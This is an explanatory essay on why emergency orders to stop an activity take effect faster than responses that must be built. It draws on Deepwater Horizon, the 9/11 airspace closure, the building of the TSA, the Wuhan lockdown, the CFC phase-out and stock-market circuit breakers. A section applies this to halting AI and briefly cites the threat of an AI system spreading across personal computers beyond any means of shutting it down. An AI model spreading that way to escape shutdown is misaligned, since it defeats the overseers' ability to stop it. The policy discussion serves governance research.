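# Why emergency orders to stop are faster than responses that must be built, and whether halting AI counts as fast

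## Orders that stop something and responses that must be built

In an emergency, officials can order an activity to stop, or they can build something that does not exist yet. Orders to stop, such as the closing of American airspace on 11 September 2001, often take effect within hours or days. Responses that need new equipment, staff or organisations usually take months or years. Researchers disagree about which kind of response an order to halt artificial intelligence (AI) would be.

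The Deepwater Horizon blowout in the Gulf of Mexico drew both kinds of response. On 20 April 2010, an oil well almost a mile under water blew out beneath the drilling rig. BP, the company responsible for the well, had no tested way to close it except by drilling a second well to meet it, which takes months. Its engineers designed and built new devices during the spill until a cap held in mid-July, after 87 days of leaking, according to *Stopping the Spill*, a draft staff paper for the official inquiry, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill. On 27 May, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. It took effect on 30 May and halted work on 33 rigs in the Gulf, according to *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue* from IADC, a drilling contractors' association that keeps pages of the inquiry's report online.

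Salazar's moratorium was a stop order, which people obey by ceasing an activity or not starting it. BP's cap was a building response, which works only once new equipment, staff, procedures or organisations exist. A company that had planned to begin a deepwater well in June complied with the moratorium by doing nothing. But a stop order needs somebody to obey it. Salazar could halt 33 rigs because crews were running them, while no order could stop the leaking well, since nobody controlled it any longer.

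Many measures mix orders to stop with responses that must be built, including the drilling moratorium. Crews who were part-way through a well had to secure it "at the next safe opportunity", according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Issues Directive to Guide Safe, Six-Month Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling* (2010). An abandoned half-drilled hole is a hazard, so those crews had to do more work before they could stop. The U.S. Department of the Interior (2010) announced the moratorium alongside recommendations that included recertifying floating rigs' blowout preventers, the stacks of valves that are supposed to seal a well in an emergency. In the Covid lockdowns of 2020, governments could close shops by decree, but many had to set up payment schemes from scratch to keep households solvent while the shops stayed shut.

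### Where the time goes

Asking how fast a response was involves several questions. Detection delay is the time from the start of a danger until someone able to act recognises it. Decision delay is the time from that recognition until someone issues an order, and compliance time runs from the order until the activity has stopped. The stop then has to hold for as long as the danger lasts. The final stage is exit, when the stop is lifted after people meet any conditions set for lifting it.

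Economists made most of these distinctions long ago. In *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948), Milton Friedman split the delay in any policy meant to offset a disturbance into three lags: from the need for action to the recognition of that need, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. He ranked the government's tools by the second lag. A central bank can buy or sell securities very promptly, a tax change has to wait while taxpayers and collectors learn of it and new forms are printed, and public spending takes longest. He conjectured that the ranking reverses for the third lag, with spending taking effect soonest once it has begun and the central bank's purchases taking effect last. By 1972, when the Brookings Institution paper *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* appeared, the three lags were a standard argument against governments that try to steer the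 economy.

Later textbooks reduced the scheme to two lags. The glossary of a McGraw Hill macroeconomics textbook defines the inside lag as the time between a disturbance and the action taken on it, and the outside lag as the time the policy then needs to take effect. A Macmillan textbook has students work out whether monetary or fiscal policy has the longer inside lag, and which has the longer outside lag. Calling a policy "fast" is therefore ambiguous unless the lag is specified.

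Stop orders fit Friedman's scheme with some adjustment. A central bank's action takes effect only after banks, firms and households have each reacted in turn, whereas a regulator that tells a rig to stop drilling is ordering nearly the exact effect it wants. Friedman did not think stopping was always quick, though. He wrote that officials cannot cut public spending overnight any more than they can raise it, at least not without considerable waste on abandoned projects. His scheme also ends once the policy has worked, so it does not cover keeping a stop in place or lifting it.

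Friedman drew up his list to argue for automatic rules, which have no recognition lag because nobody needs to notice anything before they operate. The equivalent for stop orders is a trigger, a condition agreed in advance that brings a stop into force without a new decision. A trigger can cut decision delay to almost nothing, but it shortens detection delay only if a person or instrument is monitoring the condition.

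By these measures the moratorium looks much slower. Salazar gave the order 37 days after the blowout, following a 30-day review by several agencies, and it took effect three days later. BP was discussing a relief well on 21 April, the day after the blowout, and the first relief rig began drilling on 2 May. The building response therefore had a decision delay about five weeks shorter than the stop order's, but it was slower at every later stage. The comparison is a little unfair to Salazar, because BP had oil pouring out of a known hole, while the moratorium guarded against a second blowout that might never have happened. BP also didn't spend all of its 87 days building. According to IADC's *Capping Stack*, it discussed a tight-sealing cap within a week but shelved the idea, partly for fear that closing the well would force oil out sideways into the rock.

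Exit took longest. The Interior Department issued new safety rules on 30 September 2010 and lifted the moratorium some weeks later, but companies had to meet the rules before they could get a permit, and some of them complained of a "de facto moratorium". Part of what they needed was hardware. Four oil companies had promised in July to create a standing system for containing the next blowout. A timeline from the Marine Well Containment Company (2011), the firm that resulted, gives 17 February 2011 as the day on which an interim version was ready, almost nine months after the drilling stopped. That April the Marine Well Containment Company's chief executive told Congress that a number of new permits had gone to drillers who relied on it. (Boeing's 737 MAX, which regulators grounded within days in 2019, stayed on the ground far longer because its exit also needed engineering.)

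The 7-1-7 target in public health allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the authorities and seven more to complete a set of first responses. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* covers 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022. Detection took a median of six days, but the slowest case took 157. Notification usually happened on the day of detection and never took more than 24 days. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* assessed 1,435 events in Thailand in 2024 and early 2025 and found a median detection time of zero days, though only half of the events met the whole target. Both datasets contain only outbreaks that were eventually detected, so the longest detection delays are presumably longer than those recorded.

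The early stages can matter a lot. Suppose, for example, that a cattle disease spreads through livestock markets, the number of infected animals doubles every five days, and closing the markets ends the spread.

| Day | Event | Part of response time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ten animals are infected | Danger begins |
| 20 | A laboratory identifies the disease and tells the ministry | Detection delay: 20 days |
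| 29 | The minister signs an order closing every market | Decision delay: 9 days |
| 29¼ | The last market shuts | Compliance time: 6 hours |
| 120 | Markets reopen, after four weeks without a case and with a testing scheme running | Stop held for about 91 days, then exit |

Closing every market within six hours of the minister's signature is excellent compliance, but those six hours are less than one per cent of the time between the first infection and the last closure. By then the ten infected animals have become about 577. If every market had shut the moment the minister signed, there would have been about 557. If the laboratory had been a week quicker, there would have been about 219. Closing the markets is still much faster than developing a vaccine, which would have taken a year after the same 20 days of detection delay. The stop order is faster only in the step after the signature,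 which is usually all that people mean when they call such an order fast.

The closure also does nothing for the 577 animals already infected. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about AI. Once harmful effects have spread into other systems, stopping the source may prevent further damage but leave the earlier damage in place. The preprint sets out a sequence of detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening, and warns that late or unreliable detection can leave a working means of stopping unused. It adds that the steps can overlap. An automatic limit can act on a warning sign before anyone has worked out what is wrong, which is also Friedman's case for automatic rules.

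### What "halting AI" could mean

Here, an AI model is a program that has learned from examples. It stores what it has learned in its weights, a very large collection of numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computer chips can run the model.

A training run is the computation that produces or improves those numbers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by more than 100 experts, the first and largest stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which some developers own and others rent. Post-training follows, and often includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it based on its scores. In deployment, a company may offer the model to customers over the internet while keeping the weights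 on its own servers, or use it only internally, where outsiders see little of it. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download, and they cannot recall these open-weight models.

So an order to "halt AI" could require different things. It could require a company to switch off a run that is under way, withdraw a product, or stop using a model internally. It could also forbid anyone to start a run above a certain size, which companies, like the drillers with new wells, would obey by not starting. The choice matters because the largest runs are no longer the source of much recent progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains increasingly to post-training and to letting models compute for longer when people use them. An order that stopped only the large first-stage runs would allow both to continue.

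In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) group the measures needed for a halt by what an authority must be able to restrict: training, post-training, or inference (running a finished model). If a dangerous model already exists, they argue, limits on training matter less and the authority has to control who runs the model and where. They think shutting down an AI system confined to data centres would be relatively straightforward. If the system has spread across personal computers, they are unsure that any technical means would work, and the authorities would first have to find the machines running it. That problem is much closer to the one Salazar faced with the leaking well than to the one he faced with the 33 rigs.

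### Two disputes

People dispute whether stop orders are fast in themselves or only because of earlier preparation. The moratorium apparently needed no new equipment or agency, but it relied on an existing federal regulation and on a permit office that could enforce much of it by refusing to consider applications. Without permits to withhold, Salazar would have had to find another way to make the drillers comply, which might have taken a while. One view is that this matters little, because such laws and offices already exist for most activities and nobody builds them for the emergency. The other is that they are part of the response, but the time spent building them isn't counted because it was spent years earlier.

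The Gulf case also supports the suspicion that governments order stops when they have failed to build a response. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Drilling Moratorium Working Group Report* (2010), written at the inquiry's request, concluded that the need for a moratorium reflected how unprepared government and industry were. This is the panel's judgement, but it fits how the moratorium ended, with new rules and new containment equipment.

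The other dispute is whether halting AI is an order to stop something or a response that must be built. Those who expect a quick halt can point out that large training runs need an enormous number of chips and a company able to switch them off. Those who expect a slow one answer that a company's ability to stop its own run does not give a government the ability to stop everyone's. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) favours an eventual worldwide halt to frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their time). It uses the name "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure needed to halt on demand, and calls for humanity to build it in advance. On that account, a halt is itself a response that must be built, and that work is unfinished.

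*The Law of Stop* (2026) examined 1,213 recorded AI incidents and found that someone halted the system in only 241 of them, about a fifth. Of the five means of stopping, built-in technical kill switches were the least common. These figures are not direct evidence about frontier models, since the incidents include a shopping-mall security robot that rolled over a child and a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist messages. They also exclude any harm that somebody prevented in time, because it would never have entered the database. Nor do they show whether kill switches were rarely used because they were missing or because somebody found it easier to withdraw the product or suspend a permit.

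## The case that stopping is faster than building

People who think stop orders are fast by nature can accept that preparation helps. They claim that stopping needs less than building does, whatever the activity. Suppose a government facing an epidemic wants to add hospital beds and prevent football crowds. More beds require buildings, equipment and nurses, while empty stadiums require only that people stay at home. One minister with the legal power can cancel every match without knowing which ones would have spread the disease. If a club plays anyway, passers-by can hear the crowd, whereas checking whether a new ward has enough nurses takes an inspector.

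### Clearing the sky

The attacks of 11 September 2001 are a fairly good test of this view, because the US government responded both by ordering activity to stop and by building new measures. Hijackers flew one airliner into the World Trade Center in New York at 8:46 a.m. and another at about 9:03. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, then banned take-offs across a growing area. According to an FAA chronology, its Boston centre stopped departures from New England and eastern New York State at 9:04. By 9:08 the ban covered any flight in the country bound for or through New York's airspace, and at 9:25 it covered every civilian take-off.

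Before the 9:25 order, a manager at the FAA's Command Center in Herndon, Virginia, which oversees air traffic nationally, asked headquarters whether it wanted a nationwide stop. While executives discussed the question, the Command Center "went ahead and ordered one anyway", according to *Staff Statement 17*, a paper from the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks. At 9:42 the Command Center learned from television that a plane had struck the Pentagon. Its national operations manager, Ben Sliney, told all FAA facilities to instruct every aircraft to land at the nearest airport. The Commission called the landing order unprecedented and found that about 4,500 aircraft soon landed without incident.

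The FAA's chronology puts the order to land at 9:45 a.m. and the clearing of the airspace over the 48 contiguous states at 12:15 p.m., two and a half hours later. Dwyre (2021), in *Shutting Down the Sky*, an account from the National Archives, gives 12:16, while AIN (2007), an aviation news service, has the last civilian flight landing at 2:07 p.m. The later time may include flights outside the 48 states. AIN also found official counts of the aircraft in the air that ranged from 4,300 to 4,873. In his *Statement of Secretary of Transportation Norman Y. Mineta* (2001), issued that evening, Mineta said that he had ordered the FAA to ground commercial traffic, whereas the 9/11 Commission credits Sliney with the order to land. On any of these accounts, the country cleared its airspace within four and a half hours of the order.

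Sliney's order also shows why it helps to be blunt. Controllers could land every plane without knowing which ones had been hijacked. A response aimed only at hijacked planes would have required them to know, and they were badly confused that morning. At 9:21, 35 minutes after American 11 hit the World Trade Center, the FAA told the military that it was still in the air and heading for Washington. American 77, which hit the Pentagon, had flown towards Washington undetected for 36 minutes. Controllers also suspected a Delta flight that nobody had hijacked.

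Every crew was also going to land anyway, and the order changed very little about most Southwest Airlines crews' flights. Southwest flew mostly direct routes between pairs of cities, and only three of its aircraft needed to land somewhere other than their destinations, according to AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was ‘Organized Mayhem’* (2001).

The same people moved much more slowly on whether to request fighters. At about 9:36, the FAA's Cleveland centre asked whether anyone had requested fighters to intercept United 93, the fourth hijacked plane. The Command Center replied that people well above them in the chain of command had to decide. At 9:49 the Command Center raised the matter with headquarters, where an official answered that "everybody just left the room". United 93 crashed at 10:03, and the 9/11 Commission found that nobody at FAA headquarters asked the military for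 help with it. The fighters already existed, so nothing had to be built. Sliney could order aircraft to land on his own authority, but he could not send fighters.

The effect of the stop is harder to judge. All four hijacked planes had taken off by 8:42, before the first crash, so a ban on take-offs could only guard against a fifth hijacking. The hijackers on United 93 had no intention of obeying an order to land, and that plane crashed in Pennsylvania after its passengers fought back. But the order did clear thousands of other aircraft from the sky, which would have made any remaining hijacked plane much easier to identify.

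### Bringing the flights back

Mineta began to lift the stop the next day, when he let diverted flights continue to their original destinations with only their original passengers. He reopened the airspace to commercial flights at 11 a.m. on 13 September, just under two days after it had emptied. In a statement that day, which appears with the FAA's *Airports to Remain Closed, Mineta Says* (2001), he warned that "a system as diverse and complex as ours cannot be brought back up instantly". Each airport had to empty and search its terminals before it could reopen. Within hours of the reopening, the FAA again suspended flights to New York's airports because of unspecified FBI activity (McAlary, Voice of America, 2001).

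Other flights waited longer. Private pilots directed by air traffic control could take off again on 14 September, except near New York and Washington. The FAA lifted most restrictions on pilots navigating by sight on 19 September. Reagan National Airport, across the river from Washington, reopened on 4 October with six airlines serving eight cities.

Many of the security measures introduced with the reopening were also orders to stop something. Airlines had to stop kerbside and hotel check-in, and people without tickets could no longer walk to the gates. By October, passengers could not carry items such as corkscrews, golf clubs and pool cues into the cabin. The other quick measures used existing personnel. Airport and airline staff searched the planes, and on 27 September President George W. Bush asked state governors to post the National Guard, the part-time military reserve, at every commercial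 airport.

### Rebuilding airport security

Bush also announced plans that day to add armed air marshals, pay for cockpit changes and put the federal government in charge of screening passengers. He said full implementation might take four to six months.

Congress took until 19 November, 69 days after the attacks, to pass the Aviation and Transportation Security Act and send it to Bush for signature. The act created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and gave it a year to put federal screeners in 429 airports and until the end of 2002 to have explosives detection machines check every checked bag. The TSA had 13 employees in January 2002, according to *Aviation Security* (Dillingham, 2003), testimony from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

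The TSA took legal charge of airport security that February, but on the first day the same screeners were still working at the checkpoints, and officials said passengers would see little difference at first, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Air security now fully in federal hands*. Hiring took most of the year. By 13 July the agency had hired 2,475 of the 33,000 passenger screeners it then thought it needed (GAO, 2002). Federal officials picked the final workforce of more than 44,000 from 1.4 million candidates and met the November deadline, according to Government Executive's *Transportation agency hires 44,000 screeners; union aims for them* (2002).

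The machines took longer to put in place than the people. The TSA planned to install about 1,100 explosives detection systems and 6,000 smaller devices that look for traces of explosives. In June 2002, airports were using 200 of each. The larger machines were the size of an SUV, so some airports had to rearrange their terminals to fit them. According to Government Executive's *TSA chief* (2002), the contractor, Boeing, had not begun to assess 161 of the 429 airports that September, and without an assessment nobody knew how many machines an airport needed. The delay doesn't seem to have come from a lack of effort. The DOT Inspector General's *Progress in Implementing Provisions of the Aviation and Transportation Security Act* (2002), testimony given in July 2002, says the agency "could not be working any faster or harder than it already is".

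At the end of 2002 the TSA was using explosives-detection machines for about 90 per cent of checked bags. For the rest it relied on dogs, hand searches and matching bags to passengers on board. A few airports received waivers for up to another year, and airport representatives told the GAO that some would miss that deadline as well. Airlines finished strengthening cockpit doors by April 2003.

| Measure | Date or time | Time since the first crash |
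|---|---|---|
| Ban on all civilian take-offs | 9:25 a.m., 11 September 2001 | 39 minutes |
| Airspace over the 48 states clear | 12:15 p.m., 11 September 2001 | About 3½ hours |
| Screening law signed | 19 November 2001 | 69 days |
| Federal screeners at 429 airports | 19 November 2002 | 14 months |
| Explosives detection for about 90% of checked bags | 31 December 2002 | Nearly 16 months |
| Strengthened cockpit doors | April 2003 | 19 months |

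The TSA's 14 months were quick by peacetime standards. In July 2001 an advisory council had told Congress that the FAA took an average of five years to complete a rule. That same month the agency issued final security rules that followed from the 1996 crash of TWA 800. The TSA had public support, money and a legal deadline, which removed most of the usual delays. Its 14 months were still about 4,000 times as long as the two and a half hours it took to land the aircraft.

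### Why each extra approval matters

In *Implementation* (1973), political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky offered an explanation for why building is slow. They studied a 1960s federal programme meant to create about 3,000 jobs in Oakland, California, through public works such as an aircraft hangar and a marine terminal. Almost everyone involved agreed with the aim, yet years of effort produced very few jobs. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 clearances, or separate occasions on which some participant had to agree before work could go on.

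Their argument is that if each clearance independently has a probability *p* of succeeding, the probability that all *n* succeed is *pⁿ*. At 95 per cent each, five clearances all succeed about 77 per cent of the time, fourteen less than half the time, and seventy 2.8 per cent of the time. Even if every participant is 99 per cent likely to agree, all seventy clearances succeed only about 49 per cent of the time, so the programme can fail without anyone being obstructive.

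On this account, stop orders are fast because they need very few clearances. The ban on take-offs needed one, from headquarters, and the Command Center didn't wait for it. The screening programme needed a vote in Congress, an assessment of each airport, changes to terminals, and background checks on tens of thousands of people.

But the model would also predict that the screening programme had almost no chance, and the TSA largely succeeded. In *Improbable Implementation*, Alexander (2008) treats this as a general paradox, because if the model is right, it is odd that any federal programme works. He re-examines the evidence for the chosen probabilities and how sensitive the result is to them, and notes that an earlier critic, Bowen, had dropped the assumption of independence. That assumption is hard to defend, since somebody who approved a building's plans will probably approve the plumbing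 too, and officials often join a project once it looks likely to succeed.

A refusal is also rarely final. Suppose that participants who refuse at first can be asked once more, with the same 95 per cent chance of agreeing. Each clearance now succeeds 99.75 per cent of the time, and all seventy succeed about 84 per cent of the time. Asking again takes time, however. If each request takes a week, and officials seek clearances one at a time and keep asking until they get a yes, seventy clearances take about 74 weeks on average, and five take a little over five weeks. With this change, the model predicts that most programmes will be late rather than fail, which fits airport security much better.

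Officials can shorten the wait by collecting several approvals at one meeting or by seeking them at the same time, much as the TSA recruited across the country at once. But even with every approval, the TSA would still have had to move walls in terminals and train screeners.

Sliney's stop order depended on thousands of crews, but their chances of complying don't have to be multiplied together, because the crews could all act at once and each landing was useful in itself. If each crew had a 95 per cent chance of complying, the probability that all 4,500 would do so is practically zero, but controllers could expect to have only about 225 aircraft left to worry about. Half-finished airport screening has no such advantage, since a hijacker can choose an airport where the work isn't done.

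### A fast hospital and a slow ban

Early on 23 January 2020, the government of Wuhan, China, announced that it would close the city's transport links because of the new coronavirus. The closure took effect at 10 a.m., about eight hours later. The same day, the city decided to build a 1,000-bed hospital, Huoshenshan, on open ground. Builders handed it over on 2 February, and it took its first patients within two days.

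Wuhan built a hospital in ten days, which is remarkably fast and shorter than the 37 days between the Gulf blowout and Salazar's order to stop drilling. Building in one emergency can therefore be faster than stopping in another. Within Wuhan, though, the lockdown was still about thirty times as fast as building the hospital.

The builders also made relatively little of the hospital from scratch in those ten days. They assembled it largely from factory-made rooms and drew on the design of a hospital that Beijing had put up in 2003 during the SARS epidemic. About 1,400 medical staff, already trained, came from the armed forces. The city's leaders could also commandeer land and workers without much negotiation, as one would expect of a fast project from Pressman and Wildavsky's work. A response that must be built can apparently be very quick when its parts and staff already exist and few people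 have a veto, although the TSA in 2001 had neither advantage.

The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) is awkward for the opposite reason. An order to stop making a chemical is clearly a stop order, yet this one took effect slowly. Factories used these gases in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, at first required countries only to halve CFC production and consumption by the late 1990s. Later amendments set an end date of 1996 for richer countries and 2010 for developing ones.

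The delay came mostly from uses of CFCs that were hard to replace. Spray cans were easy to do without or to fill with something else, and the United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978. Refrigeration was much harder. Chemical companies had to find replacement gases, test whether they were poisonous and build plants to make them, and manufacturers had to redesign equipment. Asthma inhalers took longest. Regulators exempted them because patients could not wait for a substitute, and pharmacies in the United States sold some CFC inhalers until the end of 2008. In effect, most of the order to stop using CFCs had to wait until companies had developed and produced replacements.

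These cases suggest that a stop is fast when people can do without whatever is stopped for a while. Most passengers on 11 September could wait two days, drive or stay at home. Investors can usually wait a few minutes when a stock exchange's circuit breaker halts trading after a steep fall, and airlines often have other planes to use when a regulator grounds one type. But people could not go without refrigerated food for ten years while chemists looked for a new refrigerant.

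The condition also helps to explain why fast stops have exceptions. On 11 September the Command Center still released medical, military and police flights, though it required the name and social security number of everyone on board. A short FAA history describes something similar during the air traffic controllers' strike of August 1981. Two days after the strike began, the agency had airlines cancel about half of their scheduled peak-hour flights at 22 major airports, while giving priority to medical emergencies. It then dismissed about 11,400 controllers and had to hire and train new ones while supervisors and military controllers filled in. Cutting flights took two days because many travellers could put off a trip, but rebuilding the workforce took much longer.

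How long people can do without something depends on stocks, substitutes and money. Wuhan's closure was quick to order, but it lasted 76 days, and part of the response had to be built once households ran out of supplies and officials and volunteers had to bring food to millions of people at home. For AI, this partly separates training from deployment. Customers don't yet depend on a model that is still in training, so a pause resembles a postponed flight. Withdrawing a model that a hospital already uses to run its records is closer to taking away the refrigerators.

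### Stops that people forget

People remember the order that grounded flights in September 2001 because it worked, and stops that fail get much less attention. In August 2014 Liberia's government sealed off West Point, a crowded district of the capital, Monrovia, to contain Ebola. Residents clashed with the security forces, a teenage boy died of his wounds, and the government lifted the quarantine after about ten days. The order had every feature that is supposed to make a stop fast, since it was blunt, easy to monitor, and issued by one authority. But it cut people off from food and work, which few of them could do without.

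There is a subtler form of the same bias. Officials seldom order a stop that they expect to be slow or impossible. The negotiators at Montreal didn't call for all CFC factories to close within a week and then watch the order fail, because they chose a phase-out from the start. The stop orders on record are therefore mostly ones that somebody already thought would work. Memory may distort the building side too. Slow projects leave behind years of audits and hearings, as the TSA's did, while a small building job that finishes on time leaves very little. (Huoshenshan became famous because ten days is so unusual.)

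This seriously weakens any general figure, such as the ratio of 4,000 between the TSA's 14 months and the time it took to land the aircraft. It also weakens the idea that people will obey an order quickly just because it only forbids something. It matters much less for the comparison within 2001, where one government faced one set of attacks. The TSA was slow because it had to find tens of thousands of people and install thousands of machines, and those jobs would have taken just as long if the order to land had gone badly.

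A fair estimate of how often stops are fast would need a list of emergency stops that includes those crowds ignored and those officials considered and dropped. No such list seems to exist, so the safest claim is that stopping is usually faster than building within the same emergency, provided that the people who must stop can afford to.

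## The case that a fast stop depends on earlier building

Ben Sliney's order to land reached thousands of crews quickly because air traffic controllers were already tracking them on radar and talking to them by radio. The government had spent decades building that system, so people who think fast stops depend on preparation would call clearing the sky the last step of a very long response.

The same argument suggests that responses that must be built can also be fast if people prepare for them. A fire engine can reach a burning house within minutes, but a town that starts recruiting firefighters after the fire begins will lose the house. On this view, the important difference is whether anyone prepared for the emergency. For a stop order, the preparation includes instruments to detect the danger, a law that lets someone give the order, a way to reach the people who must obey, and some practice.

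A fair test would compare the same kind of stop with and without that preparation. The American stock market comes close to this test because it had to stop without a plan in October 1987 and with one in March 2020.

### From the 1987 crash to a rule

On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6 per cent. The next day, trading stopped piecemeal, with no overall plan. By midday, sellers so outnumbered buyers that trading in many individual shares had stopped. Major options exchanges and several futures exchanges suspended trading without coordinating with one another, amid rumours that some clearing houses, which settle trades, were in financial trouble. This account comes from a staff report for the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), a committee of the heads of the main American financial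 regulators.

President Reagan appointed a task force under Nicholas Brady, a former senator, which took 60 days to study the crash and reported on 8 January 1988, according to a statement from the Reagan Library (1988). Brady's panel recommended that the markets plan coordinated halts in advance, so as not to depend on "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". (An electrical circuit breaker cuts the current before the wiring overheats.)

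Getting everyone to agree took longer. John Phelan, the head of the New York Stock Exchange, accepted much of the analysis but did not endorse new circuit breakers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Exchange Head Backs Panel’s Crash Analysis*. In May the regulators proposed a one-hour halt if the Dow fell 250 points and a two-hour halt at 400 points. According to the paper's *‘Circuit Breaker’ Proposed to Limit Markets’ Volatility*, one member of Brady's panel thought this too timid. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, approved the rules on 19 October 1988, a year to the day after the crash. It had taken a year to build the first version of a stop that would take effect in moments.

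The breaker went unused for nine years and became outdated. A fall of 250 points was 12 per cent of the Dow in 1988 but only 4.5 per cent by July 1996, because the index had risen so much. The exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but the Dow kept climbing. On 27 October 1997 it fell 350 points by 2:36 p.m., which halted trading for 30 minutes. It then fell another 200 points within 24 minutes of reopening, and the breaker closed the market for the day. Staff of the President's Working Group concluded that the first halt had been unnecessary, since the markets were working well and the Dow had fallen by as large a percentage on 11 earlier days since 1945. Even an unused trigger apparently needs to be kept up to date.

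The exchanges switched to percentages in 1998, with the first halt at 10 per cent. That was too high to stop trading in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9 per cent and recovered within minutes. The present rules, which took effect in 2013, use the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, and measure its fall from the previous day's close. A 7 per cent fall halts trading for 15 minutes, and a 13 per cent fall halts it for another 15. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the market closes. A 20 per cent fall at any time ends trading for the day.

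### Four halts in ten days

As Covid spread in March 2020, the S&P 500 hit the 7 per cent trigger for a trading halt on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. On the 16th it did so one second after the market opened. The SEC asked the exchanges to review what had happened, and the resulting *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) explains how a halt works.

The index updates every second. A program compares each new value with three trigger levels it calculated before the market opened, and sends a message as soon as the index crosses one. The exchanges then send a halt message for each share and fund they list. In March 2020, more than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading this way. The detection delay was about a second, and there was no decision delay.

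The slowest step in the chain still relied on people. CME, the main exchange for S&P 500 futures, did not receive the automatic messages. Its staff waited to hear of each halt on a conference call, then stopped trading by hand about a minute late. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during these delays. Even this manual process depended on preparation, because the New York Stock Exchange had opened the call each time before the index had fallen 7 per cent. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the halts began.

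Rehearsal mattered too. The firms that distribute prices test the breaker four times a year, and every exchange has to take part in at least two of the tests. In 2019, while preparing for the first test of how to reopen the day after a 20 per cent fall, they discovered that the exchanges planned to reopen in different ways and that one of the central price feeds would have rejected some closing prices. The market had never hit this last trigger, so the first test would otherwise have been a real crash. The exchanges changed their procedures in March 2020, the same month as the halts.

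The MWCB Working Group concluded that the breaker had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market without causing harm. Every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The exchanges were assessing their own system, though, with advisers from large trading firms. An academic study, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, was a little less favourable. It found that prices swung more and trading cost more immediately after each reopening, but that the halts drew buyers to the worst-hit shares and helped to stabilise the market overall.

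The difference between 1987 and 2020 is what the preparation view would predict. The comparison is imperfect, because the worst one-day fall in March 2020 was about 12 per cent, roughly half the size of the 1987 crash, and the exchanges' computers could by then handle far more trading. But faster computers alone would not have made the exchanges stop together.

### China's four-day breaker

China had most of the same machinery, but its circuit breaker lasted four trading days. The exchanges published the rules on 4 December 2015, and they took effect on 1 January 2016. Trading would pause for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, rose or fell by 5 per cent, and stop for the day at 7 per cent. The exchanges had first proposed a 30-minute pause but shortened it because investors thought it was too long, according to Wenhui Daily (2015). Some people in the market had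 also argued that China hardly needed a breaker, since it already limited how far each share could move in a day.

The market opened for the year on 4 January, hit both triggers and closed about an hour and a half early. Before trading began the next morning, the China Securities Regulatory Commission defended the breaker, saying that the system was entirely new, that China had no experience with it and that the market would need time to adapt, according to Science and Technology Daily's *证监会发声明回应大股东减持、熔断机制* (2016). But on 7 January the index had fallen 5 per cent by 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the market opened. Trading resumed at 9:57, and within about two minutes the index was down 7 per cent and the market had closed again. Nearly 2,000 shares had fallen as far as their daily limits allowed, according to Tang (唐, 2016).

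The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, effective the next day. Its spokesman said that the breaker was not the main cause of the slump but had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

China's problem was badly placed triggers, which were much like the ones American exchanges had given up in 1998. It had the authority, the software and the messages, and the stop itself was not slow. According to Tang, trades went on for about a minute after each trigger, similar to CME's delay in 2020.

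| Rules | Falls that triggered a halt | Length of halts |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1988 | 250 and 400 points (12% and 19% at the time) | 1 hour, 2 hours |
| United States, October 1997 | 350 and 550 points (4.5% and 7.1% on the day) | 30 minutes, 1 hour |
| United States, April 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% | 1 hour, 2 hours, rest of the day (with different rules in the afternoon) |
| United States, since 2013 | 7%, 13% and 20% | 15 minutes, 15 minutes, rest of the day |
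| China, January 2016 | 5% and 7% | 15 minutes, rest of the day |

### The magnet effect

In China, as in New York in 1997, the second trigger was close to the first and closed the market for the day. According to Kankanews (2016), China's regulator blamed the magnet effect, in which people rush to sell before an expected halt and so cause it.

Suppose that an index has fallen 6 per cent and trading will stop if the fall reaches 7. A shareholder knows that she won't be able to sell once trading stops, whatever the news, so she would rather sell now. Anyone who buys from her risks being stuck with the shares instead, and will want a lower price. The lower price moves the index closer to the halt, which gives other shareholders more reason to sell.

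The main study of this is *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), which compares a mathematical model of a market with and without a breaker. With one, prices are generally lower, and as the market nears the trigger they swing increasingly sharply and large falls become more likely. The study found the same pattern of bigger swings and heavier trading near the trigger in S&P 500 futures between 2013 and 2020. The breaker was in force throughout, so the data include no comparable days without one. A market that has just fallen 5 per cent would probably be volatile anyway, so the case that the breaker adds to the volatility rests heavily on the model.

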